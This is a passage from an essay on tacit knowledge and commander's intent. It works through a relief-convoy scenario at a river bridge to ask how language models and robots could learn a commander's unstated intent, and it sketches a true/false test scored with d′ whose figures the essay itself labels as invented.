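The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can recognise one face among thousands without being able to explain how. Polanyi noted that the police had partly solved this problem by giving witnesses a collection of noses, mouths and other features to choose from when building up the face. People can thus sometimes pass on what they know by choosing, even when they cannot describe it.

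Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, classified tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he called some of it relational, meaning that people could put it into words but keep it secret, find it too laborious to explain, or don't realise that the other person lacks it. In the 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Some of the builders did not know which details of their own design mattered.

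Collins called knowledge somatic when it depends on the human body, as balancing on a bicycle does. He saw no obstacle in principle to machines doing the same, because engineers can write down the physics of balancing and build a device that uses it. Riding in traffic also requires knowing what local drivers expect and what their glances mean, and these conventions belong to a society and change with it. Collins called this knowledge collective and thought that people acquire it only by living among those who have it.

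His scheme removes part of the tension between the two accounts of intent by separating being unaware of a belief from being unable to state it. An officer may discover that he expects units to hand over their positions in good order only when a foreign unit fails to do so, but he can then write the expectation down. A sergeant may be fully aware that a crowd feels wrong to him and still be unable to say why. Whether a machine could hold a piece of unstated intent therefore depends on whether anyone can put it into words, or at least show it through their choices, once something has drawn attention to it.

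### A bridge, a road and a relief convoy

Pigeau and McCann's example of a force that must secure an area for relief efforts can show how this works. Suppose that a colonel gives the job to a captain, and that her staff record the order in a format like Gustavsson's:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | B Company |
| What | Secure |
| Where | The river bridge, the town, and the eight kilometres of road between them |
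| When | From 06:00 on Thursday |
| Why | To let relief convoys reach the town |
| End state | A convoy arrives every day from Saturday, and no armed group can stop one |
| Antigoal | Relief food reaches an armed group |
| Constraint | The company stays on the town's side of the river |
| Use of force | Low |

This statement of intent is better than most Klein collected because it gives the purpose, an outcome to avoid and something of the colonel's style. But on Friday evening, about 600 people fleeing fighting on the far bank cross the bridge and settle on the road for the night. About 30 of the men carry rifles and say they are protecting their families. The first convoy is due at nine the next morning, and the captain cannot reach the colonel.

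He draws on much that is not in the record. He remembers that the road runs along an embankment where the trucks cannot turn round, and that the relief agency will not let soldiers ride in them. His rules of engagement cover when he may disarm a civilian. On an earlier operation, he watched the colonel lose a day to avoid pushing armed men who were standing in a crowd. He also remembers that she was furious when soldiers threw ration packs off a lorry and people were hurt in the scramble.

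He walks among the families and decides that the men are frightened and not looking for a fight. He offers everyone a field with a well beside it and a share of the next day's food, and they clear the road before dawn. The offer appears to break the order, because some of the food will go to people with rifles, but the captain has no doubt the colonel was thinking of militias that seize food and sell it. Software that treated the antigoal as a strict limit would have ruled out the best solution.

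He stays up all night to see that the move goes well, and he will have to answer for it if it doesn't. What he used can be sorted by what could give it to a machine:

| What the captain used | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts omitted for brevity | The trucks cannot turn round on the embankment | A field, if somebody thinks of filling it in |
| Rules written elsewhere | When he may disarm a civilian | A linked document |
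| Experience of this commander | She would sooner lose a day than provoke armed men in a crowd | Training on her past orders and decisions |
| Judgements nobody could list in advance | The armed men are frightened | No field or document; training on many cases may supply some of it |
| Commitment and responsibility | He sees the move through and answers for the result | For responsibility, nothing now known |

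The captain could not always say which row he was using. He might think he had judged the armed men for himself when he was following the colonel's example. Each row covers one way of supplying the knowledge, and a single decision usually needs several.

### Facts and rules that somebody could attach

Facts left out for brevity look like the easiest part of unstated intent for a machine to hold. Holder's 2017 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, lists what a robot should receive along with its task, including the reason for the task, a map reference system that people and robots share, the relevant parts of the order, the current positions of friendly, enemy and neutral people, and the jobs that always matter, such as dealing with casualties and immediate threats.

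A machine connected to the army's databases could hold much of this better than the captain. David Noble's list of what a team needs to know includes how far each task has progressed and which deadlines are driving decisions. Software can look these up whenever they change, while a tired officer with a radio has only a rough idea of them.

Choosing the relevant facts is harder than storing them. Nobody would mention a truck's turning circle in an order, for example, until something blocked the road. Holder concluded that no fixed list could suit every situation. An army could give the robot every electronic document it has, but the robot would then have to work out which ones were relevant. If people had to do that for it, the extra work might cancel out the robot's usefulness.

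Language models have made this much more practical because they can read a whole set of orders in seconds. They are still unreliable at picking out what matters. In the planning test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, they often left out points that a single document stated outright. Linking a document therefore makes its facts available to a machine but doesn't guarantee that the machine will use them at the right moment.

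Rules written elsewhere raise the same difficulty, and when two apply at once, someone must decide which takes priority. Holder cites research on army teams which found that "if this happens, do that" rules let soldiers work together without talking, because each knows what the others will do. An intelligence sergeant told Holder that soldiers also readily understand priorities, such as whether to keep contact with the enemy or rescue a comrade when the rescue would endanger others and the mission. At the bridge, the captain has a duty to keep the road open and another to protect the families lying on it. His army's manuals cover both duties but may not settle which comes first that night.

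Armies often classify their rules of engagement, so a commercial model trained on public text will not have learned the current ones, and somebody must supply them.

### A scale of intent for robots

Holder also graded the kinds of intent a soldier might want a robot to follow. He ordered them mainly by how much the robot must interpret and how much it must already know that the soldier has not just told it:

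| Type | Example | What the robot needs beyond the words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Go to a point and watch | A list of commands, a route and a map |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Which car, and from whose viewpoint it is "behind" |
| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | Terrain, lines of sight and likely observers |
| 4. Working out the task | Search these buildings for threats | What counts as a threat here, where to look and for how long |
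| 5. Adapting the task | Break off a search to help a casualty | Ranked priorities, the plan, and signs that its next phase has begun |
| 6. Several people | Serve a whole team at once | Who does what, and whose request comes first |
| 7. No regular human input | Choose its own tasks to reach an end state | The risks and rewards of each possible action |

Holder thought only types 4 and above test whether a robot has grasped an intent. In the lower types, the soldier still tells the robot what to do, and the robot decides only how. The captain's night at the bridge would combine types 5 and 7. Holder admitted that the order might not hold in practice, since a "higher" type could be simpler in a particular application. He also regarded type 6 as partly separate from the others.

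The scale measures how much a robot must supply for itself, not how hard it is for people to give the robot that knowledge. Type 4 includes both the easiest and the hardest knowledge to give. Holder asks how sure a robot must be that an alley is clear before it moves on, and suggests 70 or 90 per cent as possible answers. Nobody may ever have written that number down, but a commander could choose one in a few seconds if a designer asked her. Knowing what looks out of place in a particular market is also type 4 knowledge, but soldiers acquire it by patrolling that market for weeks and would struggle to write it down.

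He did not expect robots in the near future to need much implicit knowledge, or to be able to use it. Whatever was essential would have to become explicit rules, such as minimising harm to people or always giving priority to casualties. Pigeau and McCann proposed the same remedy for coalitions. He also borrowed a distinction between common intent, which rests on a lifetime of experience, and command intent, which belongs to one operation at one time and place. He thought designers should concentrate on command intent.

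That is sensible advice for a robot searching a building, but it would not have been enough at the bridge, where the captain's most useful knowledge came from outside the operation. The prediction is also dated. Holder asked in 2017 how much a machine could gain from reading doctrine and soldiers' memoirs, as opposed to "living within" an army. Language models have since learned from a vast amount of such writing. They can work out tasks from orders in ordinary prose, which is Holder's type 4, though inconsistently, as the planning test showed.

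### Learning one commander's habits

The captain's knowledge of the colonel came from watching her. A machine could learn some of it from her past orders, her decisions in exercises, and her corrections to its drafts. The police method that Polanyi described suggests another source. A colonel who can't state how much risk she accepts can still say which of two plans she prefers, and software can estimate her preferences from enough such choices.

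Holder describes a small step in this direction. Researchers from the US Army laboratory and the United Kingdom had developed a restricted form of English for software to process. To train a version for intelligence work, they paired it with a working analyst and built its vocabulary and rules of inference from the exchanges between the two. Holder does not report how well it performed.

One obstacle is the shortage of examples. A colonel may command a battalion for about two years and never give an order about armed men among refugees. A model would have to combine a little evidence about her with a great deal about commanders in general, as a newly arrived captain does.

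Her written orders are also a poor source because they contain only what she chose to state, and implicit intent is the rest. The captain learned about the ration packs because he was there when she lost her temper, and no staff officer would have filed a report on it. An army that wanted a machine to learn such things would have to record how commanders react to their subordinates' decisions. Some commanders would dislike this, and others might start to react differently because they were being recorded.

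Holder also asked whether a robot should apply what it learned with one team to another mission, or share it with robots on other teams. The colonel's patience with armed men suits a relief operation but could be disastrous in an attack. A machine would need to learn when each habit applies, and it cannot learn that from a record of one kind of operation. When a new colonel takes over, everything the machine learned about the old one may no longer apply. The captain knows about the change and starts watching the new colonel, but a designer has to program the machine to do the same.

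Stewart argued that armies cannot acquire decentralised command ready-made, because trust and shared experience take a long time to develop. That remains true of people, but once a single copy of a program had learned the colonel's habits, her staff could install it in every company the same day. But all the copies would share its mistakes. If the program had wrongly concluded that she never feeds armed men, every company would turn the families away, much as a unit of Pigeau and McCann's clones would all make the same mistake.

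### Judgements nobody could list in advance

The captain judged by sight and hearing that the men were frightened, and a machine in a headquarters would need cameras or a soldier's description to do the same. He also had to know what a lowered rifle or a refusal to shake hands means in that region. This is collective knowledge in Collins's sense, and Collins doubted that computers could acquire it without taking part in human society.

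Language models make that position harder to defend, because the text they learn from records a great deal of social life. Collins's own work suggests how much can be learned through language. After decades of studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, he answered a set of technical questions alongside a specialist, and physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were the sociologist's. But he had learned the subject by talking for years with physicists who corrected him, and he never claimed that he could run their detectors. Similarly, a model may discuss refugees and militias very well and still misread the men on the bridge.

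If nobody can list the judgements in advance, an army might try to teach a machine the principles behind them, as armies do with people, and rely on it to apply them to new cases. Pigeau and McCann's guiding principles are supposed to hold in unforeseen situations, and the same chapter observes that weapon systems, rules of engagement and standard procedures generalise poorly beyond the conditions they were developed for. Training a machine on principles is useful only if they generalise better than procedures do.

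In the bridge case, an army might teach a machine why relief operations avoid force, rather than drill it on a hundred roadblocks. It would still have to test the machine on events unlike those in its training, because a good score on familiar roadblocks could mean the machine had learned only about roadblocks.

None of these routes can convey commitment or responsibility. A program will watch the road all night, which covers the useful part of commitment. But Pigeau and McCann made accepting responsibility a condition of balanced command, and that requires someone who can be held to account, which training cannot provide.

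### Holding an assumption and showing it

A machine might have learned that the colonel would feed the families and still be of limited use to her, because she has no way of knowing it learned this. She can read every line of the structured record, but it contains little of what she left unsaid. The language model may contain much more of it, but spread over billions of numbers that she cannot read.

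She can ask the machine to write down its assumptions before it acts. For the convoy order, it might list that food may go to civilians who have armed men with them, that a day's delay is acceptable, and that the company may let refugees cross the bridge. She would approve the first two but perhaps question the third, because the battalion on her left expects the bridge to be closed. Schadd and colleagues' tool gave commanders a back brief of the intent they had stated, and a list of assumptions would extend this to intent they had left unstated. Each assumption she approves becomes explicit intent, which she can also send to the human captains.

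Holder considered this kind of check essential, because even people misunderstand one another's intent. A soldier should be able to confirm at the start that the robot has the right goal and priorities, and should notice later if it departs from them. He also pointed out that before a robot can ask for clarification of an unclear order, it must recognise that it needs to ask and what to ask about.

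There are too many possible assumptions to list, and the colonel has perhaps five minutes to read them. The machine must pick the ten she would want to see, which takes the same judgement that the list was meant to check. It will tend to miss the assumptions it makes most automatically, just as she misses hers when she rereads her own order.

A written list may also be a poor guide to what the machine will do. People sometimes give sincere but wrong explanations of their own conduct, and a model can produce a plausible list that has little connection with how it chooses. If the machine has listed a day's delay as acceptable, her staff could test this by giving it a version of the bridge case in which waiting a day solves the problem, and seeing whether it waits.

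### A test with true and false statements

Leggatt's method, which was used on a coalition staff, could measure how much of a commander's unstated intent a machine has. The colonel would mark statements about her order as true or false without showing anyone her answers, and the machine would then mark the same statements. None should repeat what is in the record. One might be that she would accept a day's delay to avoid disarming men by force, and another that her soldiers should hand out the food themselves.

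The machine would answer several times, starting afresh with more to read each time: first the record alone, then the record with doctrine, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and then all of these with the colonel's past orders. Language models have already read a good deal of public doctrine, so the machine could draw on it even when given only the record. The experimenter should therefore also have it answer with no record, to show what it can guess about almost any colonel. It earns no credit for guessing, for example, that the colonel wants to avoid civilian casualties.

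The figures below are invented. They show how the results might look if half the statements were true, using the sensitivity measure d′:

| What the machine has read | True statements marked true | False statements marked true | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| The record | 70% | 45% | 0.65 |
| The record and the written rules | 78% | 35% | 1.16 |
| All of these and her past orders | 82% | 22% | 1.69 |

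In this example, the written rules and the colonel's past orders each add about 0.5 to the score. The experimenter should repeat the last step with a different colonel's orders. If the score were almost as high, the machine would have learned how colonels write in general and very little about this colonel.

The test needs far more statements than Leggatt's staff answered. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the uncertainty in a score of 1.16 is roughly 0.4 either way at the 95 per cent level. That is just about small enough to detect a step of 0.5, particularly as the machine answers the same statements each time. With the 24 statements of Multinational Experiment 3, the uncertainty would be about 1.1 either way, too large to detect any step in the table. Leggatt could use only 24 statements because he had 105 participants.

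The colonel should also mark the statements again some weeks later, when she has forgotten her first answers. If she then accepted 95 per cent of the statements she had first called true and 5 per cent of those she had called false, her agreement with herself would give a d′ of about 3.3. A machine cannot reasonably be expected to do better. The gap between 1.7 and 3.3 would measure the part of her intent that was stable but that the machine had not learned from the papers.

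The result would bear on the two accounts of implicit intent. If the machine came close to the colonel's own consistency after reading enough documents, then most of what she left unstated would have been available in writing, and expediency would explain why she left it out. If it fell well short however much it read, the 2000 explanation would look more plausible, at least for her. Neither account allows for the possibility that she might contradict herself on many of the harder statements, in which case she had no settled intent on those points for anyone to share.

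Human scores would help to interpret the machine's, so two captains, one who knows the colonel and one who doesn't, could mark the same statements. If the machine scored as well as the captain who knows her after reading her past orders, it would have learned from documents roughly what he learned by serving with her.

True-or-false statements make the task easier because the reader does not have to work out what to consider. Nobody asked the captain at the bridge whether the trucks could turn round. He had to think of it himself, and most of the language models' failures in the planning test were omissions. The experiment therefore needs another part, in which the machine receives an unexpected event and proposes a plan. The colonel should then judge whether she would accept the plan, even if she would have chosen a different one, since Stewart's objection to Shattuck's scoring applies equally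 to machines. Somebody else should invent the events after she has finished her order, as Shattuck did for his battalions, so that neither she nor the machine's designers can prepare for them.
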